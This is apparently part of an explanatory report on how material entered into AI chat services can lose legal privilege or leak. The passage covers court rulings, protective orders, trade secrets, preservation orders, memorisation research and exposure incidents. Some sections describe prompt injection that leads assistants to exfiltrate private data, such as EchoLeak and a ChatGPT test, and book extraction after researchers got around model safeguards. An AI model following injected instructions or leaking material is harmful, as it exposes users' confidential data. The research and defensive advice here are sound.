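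The work-product claim also failed. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and conceded that they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier ruling from his own district that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

The judge did not decide whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Claude might then have counted as the lawyers' agent, like the accountant in Kovel. He also didn't consider a business plan. Its stricter terms would address much of his concern about confidentiality, but a conversation with Claude would still not be a conversation with a lawyer. An employee who asks a company chatbot about a lawsuit on her own initiative therefore can't rely on the contract alone for privilege. According to the National Law Review, the most important situation still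 undecided is that of a party who has a lawyer and uses a business account.

#### Criticism of the ruling

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree with the result. If Heppner had searched Google for defence strategies and given his lawyer the printout, the printout wouldn't have been privileged either. But they think Rakoff should have stopped once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer. Companies and law firms keep privileged documents with cloud services whose privacy policies resemble Anthropic's, and this doesn't waive the privilege if the supplier takes reasonable steps to keep the documents confidential. They also cite a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court above Rakoff's held that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails.

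They worry most about clients with little money. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a client who uses an AI translator to talk to her lawyer might lose the privilege she would keep if she hired a human interpreter.

The cloud comparison is convincing for a business plan but weaker for a personal account that allows training, because a storage company doesn't normally use its customers' files to build a product for other people. But Rakoff may have overstated how much training took place. The policy he cited dates from February 2025, when Anthropic trained on personal chats only in limited cases, such as when a user sent feedback. Anthropic announced broader training that August, subject to a user setting. The opinion doesn't examine what happened to Heppner's own chats.

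### Warner v. Gilbarco and later rulings

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco, a fuel pump maker, without a lawyer. The company had demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused. He held that the material was work product and that Warner could claim the protection even though she had no lawyer. Using ChatGPT did not waive that protection, because she had not disclosed anything to her opponent or in a way likely to reach her opponent. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

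Patti had other reasons to refuse, which weaken his ruling as a precedent. Gilbarco had filed its request too late, and he considered the information irrelevant, or at best not worth the trouble of producing.

In March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell reached the same conclusion in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment case in the US District Court for the District of Colorado. She gave two reasons for not following *Heppner*. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, while Rule 26(b)(3) expressly covers a civil party's own documents. Second, Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, while Archie Morgan represented himself and so was both party and advocate. She compared chatbots to email, whose users keep some privacy even though their messages pass through a company's computers.

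State courts followed in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman privately reviewed a businessman's ChatGPT conversations and decided that they could be work product, although the businessman was not a lawyer. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, a Justice Fischer protected another litigant's exchanges with AI tools a day later and distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case.

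Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using public AI tools waives work-product protection. Much of the split comes from different facts and rules. The civil rulings fit the wording of Rule 26(b)(3), and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's refusal to grant work-product protection surprising. None of the civil rulings makes a chatbot conversation privileged, though, so they don't help someone who asks about a contract or a tax problem before anyone expects a lawsuit. Other judges are free to reject Heppner, Warner and Morgan because they are trial-court rulings.

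Experts who give evidence have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge treated the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents as part of the basis for her opinions, and that nobody had kept a complete record of them. A consultant who acts as an expert therefore has a reason to save the prompts, even though deleting them quickly is usually safer for confidential material.

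### English remarks on the "public domain"

English law has two similar protections. As Enyo Law's *AI on trial* explains, legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client to seek or give legal advice, and litigation privilege covers material created mainly for a lawsuit that someone reasonably expects.

The first English remarks on AI and privilege came in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a case about invented citations. An immigration adviser told the Upper Tribunal that he had used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise Home Office decisions on their cases. The tribunal stated that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", and that this breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It recommended "closed source" tools such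 as Microsoft Copilot for summaries.

The description doesn't match how these services work. As Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes, ChatGPT is a proprietary hosted service, not open-source. An adviser could run a truly open model, which anyone can download, on their own computer without sending the documents to anybody. Files uploaded to ChatGPT, even through a personal account, go to OpenAI, and other users can't simply look them up as they could a web page.

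The tribunal's recommendation of Copilot is also too broad. It fits Microsoft 365 Copilot under a business contract, but a lawyer who relied on it to use a personal Copilot account could face much the same problem as with ChatGPT.

A more accurate test would be whether the provider received the document in confidence. English courts have long accepted that a client can show a privileged document to a third party in confidence without losing the privilege against everyone else. That rule fits a business subscription with a duty of confidentiality well, but not consumer terms without one. The tribunal may therefore have been right about the adviser's privilege, but for the wrong reason.

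The tribunal was examining the conduct of the lawyers and advisers before it, and nobody was seeking the documents. Its remarks don't bind the High Court, which could distinguish entering text into an AI tool from publishing it. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the High Court's Chancery Division, discussed the remarks in his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He thought there might be more to say about what happens to the information, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure tool could affect the client's privilege.

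According to Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, official guidance from October 2025 gives judges similar advice for their own work, telling them to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to all the world. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't accurately describe what the provider does with the text.

### Protective orders

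In US lawsuits, each side normally has to give the other its relevant documents, even confidential ones. Courts often issue a protective order that limits who may see them and what the recipients may do with them. Anyone who receives documents under such an order has to obey it, including a consultant working as an expert for one side.

The order in Morgan covers medical and financial information, personnel files and trade secrets. Braswell added a clause on AI after rejecting both sides' wording. Nobody may now enter confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

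- The provider may not store or use the inputs to train or improve its model.
- It may disclose them to another company only if this is essential to delivering the service, and that company must have equally strict duties.
- The user must be able to have all the confidential information deleted on request.

Anyone who relies on such a contract must keep written documentation of these terms. Braswell acknowledged that the clause rules out most, if not all, free and cheap tools, and that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She also ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information. The tool's name is protected only if it reveals something about his strategy, and he hadn't shown that it did.

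A standard business plan comes close to meeting these conditions but may not meet all of them. Under Anthropic's terms, an administrator can still switch training on. An opponent could also argue that Anthropic does not delete "all" the information, because the terms make exceptions for backups and legal duties. A consultant who plans to analyse an opponent's documents with Claude would be wise to have the lawyers get the other side's agreement first.

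Other courts have gone further. In July 2025, a Minnesota federal court barred all generative AI platforms from receiving confidential data in Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council, without distinguishing consumer services from secure business ones, according to the law firm Fredrikson. The court in Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals banned only "open-loop" tools, as Smith (2026) reports in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*. But that ban covers every document an opponent hands over, even those not marked confidential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

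A chat can be protected as work product even if creating it broke a protective order. In the Texas case, Dorfman let the businessman keep his ChatGPT conversations private but ordered him to list every document from the other side that he had entered into the tool. According to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), it remained undecided whether he had broken the protective order. Older orders may cover AI tools without mentioning them. Braswell thought Morgan's original order arguably did, because it generally prohibited disclosure.

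### Trade secrets

US and EU law define trade secrets in much the same way. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The manufacturer's supplier prices could qualify. Reasonable steps don't have to be perfect, but they usually include access limits, confidentiality agreements and clear instructions to staff.

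A company can share a trade secret with suppliers and advisers and still protect it if they have a duty to keep it confidential. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court explained that someone who discloses a trade secret to people with no such duty loses their rights in it. This principle favours AI business plans that treat the customer's material as confidential, such as Anthropic's. Entering a manufacturer's prices under such a plan is legally similar to giving them to a consultancy under a non-disclosure agreement. If the manufacturer's own management put the prices into a personal account with no duty of confidentiality, an opponent could argue that the company had given the secret away.

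Who uploaded the secret also matters. If an employee broke a clear rule, the company can still argue that its precautions were reasonable. Samsung's quick ban after its engineers' uploads would support this argument. A company that saw thousands of uploads in its traffic reports and did nothing would find the argument harder to make. In the consultant's case, the manufacturer can point to the agreement she broke. But if the manufacturer had agreed to the use of any AI tool on any terms, that permission would count against it.

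Uploading a trade secret is much less likely to end its protection by making it generally known than by casting doubt on the owner's precautions. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, a California appeals court wrote in 2004 that even posting a secret on the internet doesn't necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure or short-lived. A chat that other users can't open is far less public. A competitor trying to defeat a trade-secret claim would therefore do better to challenge the owner's precautions, by asking for its AI policy, its contracts with providers and its record of what staff uploaded.

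The rulings on privilege don't settle this question because neither judge was deciding a trade-secret claim. A competitor could still cite Heppner to argue that nobody can expect confidentiality from a consumer chatbot, and the trade secret's owner could cite Morgan in response.

### The New York Times case and deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to find out how often it reproduced their articles, and this drew in some users who had done nothing to cause the litigation.

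On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Team was a business plan, so a small consultancy using it could delete a client's report and OpenAI could still have a copy months later.

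OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI then returned to its normal deletion practices but had to keep some data from April to September, stored separately from its other systems. For those months, an affected customer could not have obtained the deletion that the order in Morgan later required.

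The publishers also asked for copies of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from consumer accounts, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. It later offered to search this sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' articles. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The sample excluded Business, Enterprise, Edu and API accounts.

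The sample did not include chats that OpenAI kept only because of the preservation order, since the order and the sample covered different periods. It also couldn't include chats that OpenAI had permanently deleted before the dispute. Because OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, any single one had at most about a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. For someone with a thousand chats, the chance that at least one was included could be much higher. Removing names does little to protect a cost report if the plants and suppliers in it identify the company. However, the publishers' lawyers and experts had to keep what they received confidential.

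In Heppner, Rakoff later quoted Stein's January ruling that users do not have substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI and that it "retains in the normal course of its business". Customers with zero data retention can answer the point about retention, since there is normally no stored conversation to produce.

### Warrants and demands for a user's chats

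Prosecutors can sometimes get chat records without going to the provider. The FBI got Heppner's documents from his home, so a shorter storage period at Anthropic would not have kept them from the FBI. US investigators can also serve the provider with a warrant for the content of an account.

In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security agents were investigating a man suspected of running websites with child abuse material, who had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI for his conversations and account details, although they had already identified him by other means. OpenAI had reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, few for a service of its size. By August 2026, The Washington Post was reporting that a growing number of Americans had had their chatbot conversations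 made public in court, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can require an American provider to produce data it controls, including conversations stored in Europe or elsewhere abroad. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer. For company accounts, Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to approach the company itself rather than the provider where practical, which gives the company a chance to claim privilege before prosecutors read the material.

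Opponents in civil lawsuits usually demand chats from the person or company that wrote them. An employer that keeps transcripts of its staff's AI sessions for six years may therefore have to search all six years. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop deleting relevant transcripts. A consultancy that had promised a client to destroy them within ten days would then have to keep them, tell the client why, and restrict access to them until the dispute ends.

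## How material can get out after it has been sent

A court order to disclose confidential material leaves a record, and the customer often hears about it. The material can also get out through a memorised passage, a software fault, a shared link, an unprotected database or an attack, and then the customer may never find out. For a single uploaded document, the evidence is weakest for the route many people worry about most, which is a model repeating their secrets to a competitor.

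### How a model memorises text

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in its training material. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. One adjustment is rarely enough for the model to memorize a passage, but if the passage comes up many times, the adjustments add up and the model may become able to continue it word for word.

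*FictionalQA* (2025) describes this effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in the field. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) reports that the amount of text people can extract grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The amount grows in the same way with model size and with the length of the quotation in the prompt. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier findings that near-duplicates count for about 80% as much as exact copies, and that removing duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

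*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how many times a passage must appear in the training material before a model reproduces it. The researchers trained their own models on material that contained passages repeated between 1 and 256 times. A model with 8 billion weights began to reproduce Wikipedia passages exactly at 16 copies, although a more sensitive measure showed an effect at four. The same number of copies had less effect in a model trained on five times as much text. In smaller models, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while passages from the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. Commercial models are much larger than these, and larger models need fewer copies, but commercial models also train on far more text, which reduces the effect of a given number of copies.

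Memorisation also depends on what the model has to predict. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on examples that contained made-up four-digit codes. In this kind of training, the model learns to produce the answer but not the user's message. When the code appeared in both, the model could copy it from the message, and it barely memorised the code even after many repetitions. When the researchers removed the code from the message, the model had to learn it, and in one such run it could produce many of the codes after four repetitions. But when every code in the training material appeared only twice, the researchers found no sign of memorisation.

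A chat about the manufacturer's cost report resembles the harmless case because the wages in the model's summary also appear in the uploaded file. That is reassuring only if the provider trains on chats in this way. If it trains on whole conversations as ordinary text, the model is also trained to predict the report.

Developers can also train models to resist memorisation. The developers of the open Apertus models excluded selected tokens from the prediction task, so the models were never trained to predict a passage in full. *Apertus* (2025) reports that word-for-word recall stayed at the baseline no matter how often the test passages appeared in training. A customer usually can't tell whether a commercial provider does something similar.

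### How researchers measure extraction

A model has memorised a passage if its weights contain the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output it. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum. A shorter match may be a common phrase or text the model could work out from the prompt.

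Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how much short matches can overstate memorisation. They asked the model OLMo 2 to complete Wikipedia passages, some from its training material and some from after its training. It completed the unseen passages about 24% as often as the seen ones when the endings were only 10 tokens long, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

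But the same study found that a model can memorise a passage from a book without anyone being able to extract it. If Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns a passage a probability as low as one in 10²⁷, that could still be evidence of memorisation, because guesswork would give a far lower probability. Nobody could send enough prompts to extract such a passage.

The 37-word minimum suits copyright disputes better than trade secrets, because a competitor of the manufacturer would need only one supplier's price from the cost report, not a whole paragraph. Schwarzschild and colleagues' test with codes is closer to this problem. They ranked the true code against all 10,000 possible codes, which can show that the model gives the true one slightly more probability long before it would output that code by itself.

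### What researchers have extracted

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied a short opening from a book and tried to extract the rest, counting only near-identical passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run less than $3.

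These figures come from the most successful runs on one of the world's most copied books. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They extracted nothing from any of the four models for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books, or for a novel published after the models were trained. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the results show that a commercial provider's safeguards can fail to stop extraction.

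*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper disputes that figure because it counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and because the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. His criticism is convincing, but he accepts that some of the longer passages, of several hundred words, are genuine reproductions. He also agrees that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that it normally would not.

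Personal data can leak this way too. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for the work email addresses of 200 people at Enron, a former American energy company, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, produced 15.5% of the addresses. After further training on general-knowledge questions that contained no email addresses, it produced 37%. It produced none of the addresses the researchers had invented for fictional employees, so it was probably recalling the real ones.

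A provider therefore can't treat a single refusal as proof that a model no longer retains a piece of information. But the Enron emails are unusual business records, because a US regulator published them during its investigation and researchers have copied and reused them ever since. A model has probably been trained on many of these addresses repeatedly, which isn't true of material uploaded by one consultant.

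### Whether a rival could obtain one uploaded report

If the consultant uses a business plan whose provider doesn't train on her material, a rival can't obtain the report through memorisation, because the report never affects the model's weights. If she uses a personal account that allows training, a rival could obtain the wages or prices this way only if the provider selected the chat for training and the model retained them after seeing them perhaps once. The rival would then have to find a prompt that brings them out and recognise them as real. Unlike researchers, a rival has no original to check the model's answer against and could easily mistake an invented price for a real one.

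The report would also be a tiny part of the training material. Forty pages are roughly 27,000 tokens, or about one part in 550 million of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.

That comparison may make the risk look too small. Providers often use conversations late in training and in much smaller collections, both of which make memorisation more likely. Training data built from chats can also repeat the same text many times. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes how researchers recovered hundreds to thousands of records from bots trained on dialogues. Developers had split each dialogue into turns and included all the earlier turns with each new one, which strengthened memorisation. If five colleagues uploaded the cost report and each asked ten questions, a collection built this way could contain the report 50 times.

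Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that recall of text that appeared fewer than four times during the main stage of training is an overrated threat, while fine-tuning is a real one. The first claim is mostly right, but four copies isn't a safe limit, because Wei and colleagues' models did better on some test questions after being trained on them only once.

Nobody has measured the chance that a particular rival could extract usable figures from one uploaded report, but it is probably far below 1%, even with training switched on. None of these experiments recovered a file that a user had uploaded to a commercial chat service. Extraction is more plausible if the consultancy fine-tunes its own model on a few hundred client reports, because the collection is small, clients' names and figures recur, and the consultants who use the model know what to ask for.

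### Faults that show one user's chats to another

A hosted AI service stores many customers' chats on the same systems, so the software has to check that each chat belongs to the person opening it. If that check fails, a stranger may see the original text, without having to craft prompts to extract it or guess which parts the model invented.

Among recent incidents, Mireshghallah and Li list a flaw in Meta's AI chatbot that let users view other people's private prompts and the answers to them. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that Meta's servers had not properly checked who was entitled to see a prompt. A security researcher had told Meta about the flaw in December 2024, and Meta fixed it the next month and found no evidence of abuse.

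In March 2023, a bug in software that OpenAI's ChatGPT used for temporary storage showed some users the titles of other people's chats. A title alone, such as "Plant closure plan", could do damage. The bug may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

No contract setting prevents a programming mistake, and a promise not to train on the material doesn't protect against one. Zero data retention helps because a fault in the chat history can't expose a conversation the provider hasn't stored. Short retention periods help for the same reason. A business plan that runs on the same software as the consumer product offers less protection against such mistakes than its terms may suggest.

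### Shared caches and traffic patterns

While processing a prompt, providers temporarily store lists of numbers computed from it in a cache. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the service can reuse these numbers and start answering sooner. If customers share the cache, an outsider could send a guess and judge from the delay whether somebody else had recently sent the same text.

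Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI, and several made changes after the researchers told them. The method can confirm a guess but is bad at discovering unknown text. An outsider might learn that someone had used a particular standard contract, but could hardly work out 600 salaries. The risk disappears if the provider keeps each organisation's cache separate, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they do.

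Someone who intercepts an encrypted conversation with an AI service may still be able to work out its subject. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of the pieces. Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind, which they called Whisper Leak, in November 2025. They trained software to recognise encrypted conversations about money laundering, and it did so with high accuracy for most of the 28 models they tested.

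The observer must be able to watch the traffic, as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same wireless network might. They would learn the likely subject but not the contents, though the subject alone could matter to a company secretly planning a takeover. Microsoft, OpenAI and others responded by adding random padding to their answers. API customers can often also request the complete answer at once, which hides much of the traffic pattern. Both the cache and the traffic attacks were laboratory demonstrations, not thefts from customers.

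### Public share links

Most chat services let users create a web link to a conversation. Anyone with the link can often open it without logging in. If a search engine finds the link and the service hasn't blocked indexing, the conversation can appear in search results, even if the user meant to show it to only one colleague.

In July 2026, shared Claude conversations turned up in this way. *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they contained CVs, cryptocurrency wallet details and API keys (secret codes that let software use a paid service). *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports thousands of searchable conversations, some containing medical records. Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Similar exposures had already occurred at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose chatbot Grok had more than 370,000 conversations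 exposed through shared links, according to Mireshghallah and Li.

These incidents happened without an attack or a failure of encryption. The English tribunal described uploaded documents as being on the internet in the public domain. That is wrong for an ordinary chat but nearly right for a chat with a searchable link, which a rival could find by searching for the manufacturer's name.

An employer can remove most of this risk by choosing a business plan that limits sharing to its own staff, or by turning off public links. Employees with personal accounts have to manage their own links. Deleting a link normally takes the page offline, but it doesn't delete copies that a search engine or web archive has already made.

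### Exposed databases at resellers

Many people reach a well-known model through a smaller company's app, and that company may keep its own copy of everything they send. One wrong setting can make the copy readable by anyone who finds its address.

In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left 17.6 million files open to the public. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the researchers found more than 144,000 chat logs in the company's cloud storage, with prompts, answers and times. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth. More than 26,000 compressed files held further conversation data, including documents that users had attached, some apparently for private analysis. The exposure also affected businesses, including a manufacturer whose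 customer-support chatbot used the service.

302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, but outside researchers can't normally see who else has opened a file. The companies behind the models had not suffered a breach, and their promises about storage and training would not have helped, because the exposed copies belonged to 302.ai.

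Earlier in the year, a researcher who goes by Harry found a similar fault in Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including complete chat histories. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) says the app passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer fixed the fault within hours of Harry's report in January, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry also checked 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103 of them. He may not have chosen them at random, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for all apps, but it suggests the fault is common.

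Small AI companies aren't the only ones that have left databases unprotected. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three unprotected databases that held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair business. The article also covers a security firm's test break-in at McKinsey's assistant, Lilli. In January 2025, researchers found an open database at DeepSeek, a major model developer, with more than a million log entries that included chat history and secret keys.

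Cheaper plans can have weaker protection. In 2024, WotNot, which helps businesses build chatbots, exposed 346,000 files, including identity documents and medical records. The files seem to have come from customers on its free plan. WotNot said it gave enterprise customers private instances, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*.

In February 2025, a hacker advertised data from OmniGPT, another service that resells access to several models. According to Mireshghallah and Li, the data included more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts. A customer can avoid leaks through a reseller by buying directly from a large provider or cloud company. Otherwise, its contract with the reseller has to limit storage, because zero data retention at the model provider doesn't cover the reseller's database.

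### Breaches at suppliers and stolen logins

Attackers can obtain customer data through an AI provider's suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's site for developers. The attacker obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, but no prompts or answers. These details could help someone write a convincing fake email from OpenAI. Zero data retention would not have prevented the theft because it covers the content of requests, not account details.

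A supplier with permanent access to a customer's records can cause much greater harm. In August 2025, attackers stole access keys from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The attackers used the keys to copy data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The security company Zscaler was among those affected.

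Those records got out through a connection the companies had given an AI product, not because anyone had pasted them into a chat. Switching off model training would have made no difference, but limiting the connection to the few necessary fields would have reduced the loss.

An attacker can also sign in with a user's stolen password and read the whole chat history. Mireshghallah and Li note that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins appeared on criminal markets. Thieves usually collect such logins with malicious software on people's own computers, so the provider's security may be intact. An employer on a business plan can reduce this risk by requiring staff to sign in through the company's own system with a second proof of identity.

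### Hidden instructions in documents

A model processes the user's request and any accompanying documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a document, email or web page that an assistant is likely to process.

An assistant can leak material only if it has access to private data and a way to send something out. A chatbot that summarises one file and has no connections to other systems can at worst give a misleading summary. If the consultant's assistant can also search her mailbox and open web pages, a supplier's quotation could contain a hidden instruction to find the manufacturer's emails and pass them on.

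*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test of this kind on ChatGPT 5.2. In February 2026, the researchers asked the chatbot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. Their server log shows that ChatGPT opened the page and, five seconds later, sent personal data to an address they controlled. The test shows that the route worked on a commercial product, but the researchers acted as both the user and the attacker.

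Business products have had the same weakness. In June 2025, Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later pass on internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. In a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, an AI coding tool copied a private database into a support ticket that an attacker could read. Mireshghallah and Li list this demonstration as an incident.

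A good contract gives little protection here, because the leak happens while the model is working, and neither a ban on training nor zero data retention prevents that. The effective settings are those that limit what the assistant can reach and where it can send information. An employer can disconnect the mailbox, switch off web access for confidential work or require approval before the assistant sends anything. Mireshghallah and Li doubt the value of approval, because people have proved poor at spotting privacy problems in what an assistant does.

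### Internal files that staff should not see

An assistant connected to a company's files normally shows employees only what they already have permission to open. This protects confidential material only if the permissions are right. In many companies, someone once shared a folder with all staff and forgot about it. A salary list could sit there unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant may find it in seconds when an employee asks what her colleagues earn.

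The assistant can also process material that a correctly set restriction should block. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a fault had let Copilot summarise emails in people's Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have prevented it. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see.

For a consultancy, the worst result would be a breach of an information barrier. For example, a consultant working for one client might ask a firm-wide search tool about typical wages and get figures from a confidential report belonging to that client's competitor. The AI provider's terms don't prevent this, because the material never leaves the firm's own account. The firm has to correct its file permissions and restrict the tool to the current client's folder.

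### Which routes have caused harm

The table is ordered by evidence of actual harm, not by how alarming a demonstration looks. The order is less certain in the middle, because researchers and journalists can find an open database or a searchable chat far more easily than they can detect a colleague's misuse of an internal file.

| Route | Real incidents | Laboratory evidence | What removes or reduces the risk |
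|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier breaches and stolen logins | Criminals copied companies' records through Drift and sold chatbot logins | Not needed | Narrow connections; company sign-in with a second proof of identity |
| Exposed databases at resellers | Millions of chats open to strangers; a hacker advertised OmniGPT's data | Not needed | Buying directly; limits on the reseller's own storage |
| Public share links | Strangers could find thousands of real chats by searching | Not needed | Switching public links off |
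| Faults between users | ChatGPT users saw others' chat titles in 2023; no known abuse of Meta's flaw | Not needed | Zero data retention or short storage |
| Internal oversharing | Copilot processed emails it should have ignored; little public evidence of resulting harm | Not needed | Correct file permissions; separate folders for each client |
| Hidden instructions | Flaws in commercial products, with no customer loss in the cases above | Strong | Fewer connections; no web access for confidential work |
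| Shared caches and traffic patterns | None in the cases above | Good, but reveals little text | Separate caches; padding; complete answers instead of streaming |
| Memorisation of one uploaded report | None in the cases above | Strong for famous books, weak for text seen once | No training on the material |

The amount of research on each risk does not follow the order of the table. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% concerned leaks of training data, while only 2% dealt with assistants that leak material they have access to. Researchers have studied memorisation for years, so a low place in the table is better evidence of safety for memorisation than for hidden instructions. The risk from hidden instructions could also grow quickly as companies connect assistants to more of their mail and files.

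## Cases in which advisory firms misused client information

Most of the exposures at AI services came from faults, careless settings or break-ins. In the best-documented cases at accounting and consulting firms, a client or a government had entrusted the information to people who then passed it to another client, used it to win work or traded on it.

Some well-known scandals at these firms involved a conflict of interest but no proven leak. An adviser that works for two clients with opposing interests may serve one of them badly without passing on anything confidential. Examples include KPMG's work on the sale of the British bed maker Silentnight and McKinsey's parallel work for the US drug regulator and opioid makers.

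### Giving one client's information to another

Consolidata Services was an American company that ran payrolls for other businesses. Its accounting firm, Alexander Grant, also worked for some of those businesses. When the firm learned that Consolidata was in financial trouble, it warned some of these shared clients. Consolidata sued, arguing that the warnings had put it out of business, and the jury found in its favour. The appeal, Wagenheim v. Alexander Grant (1983), is often cited for the rule that accountants must not disclose what clients tell them in confidence.

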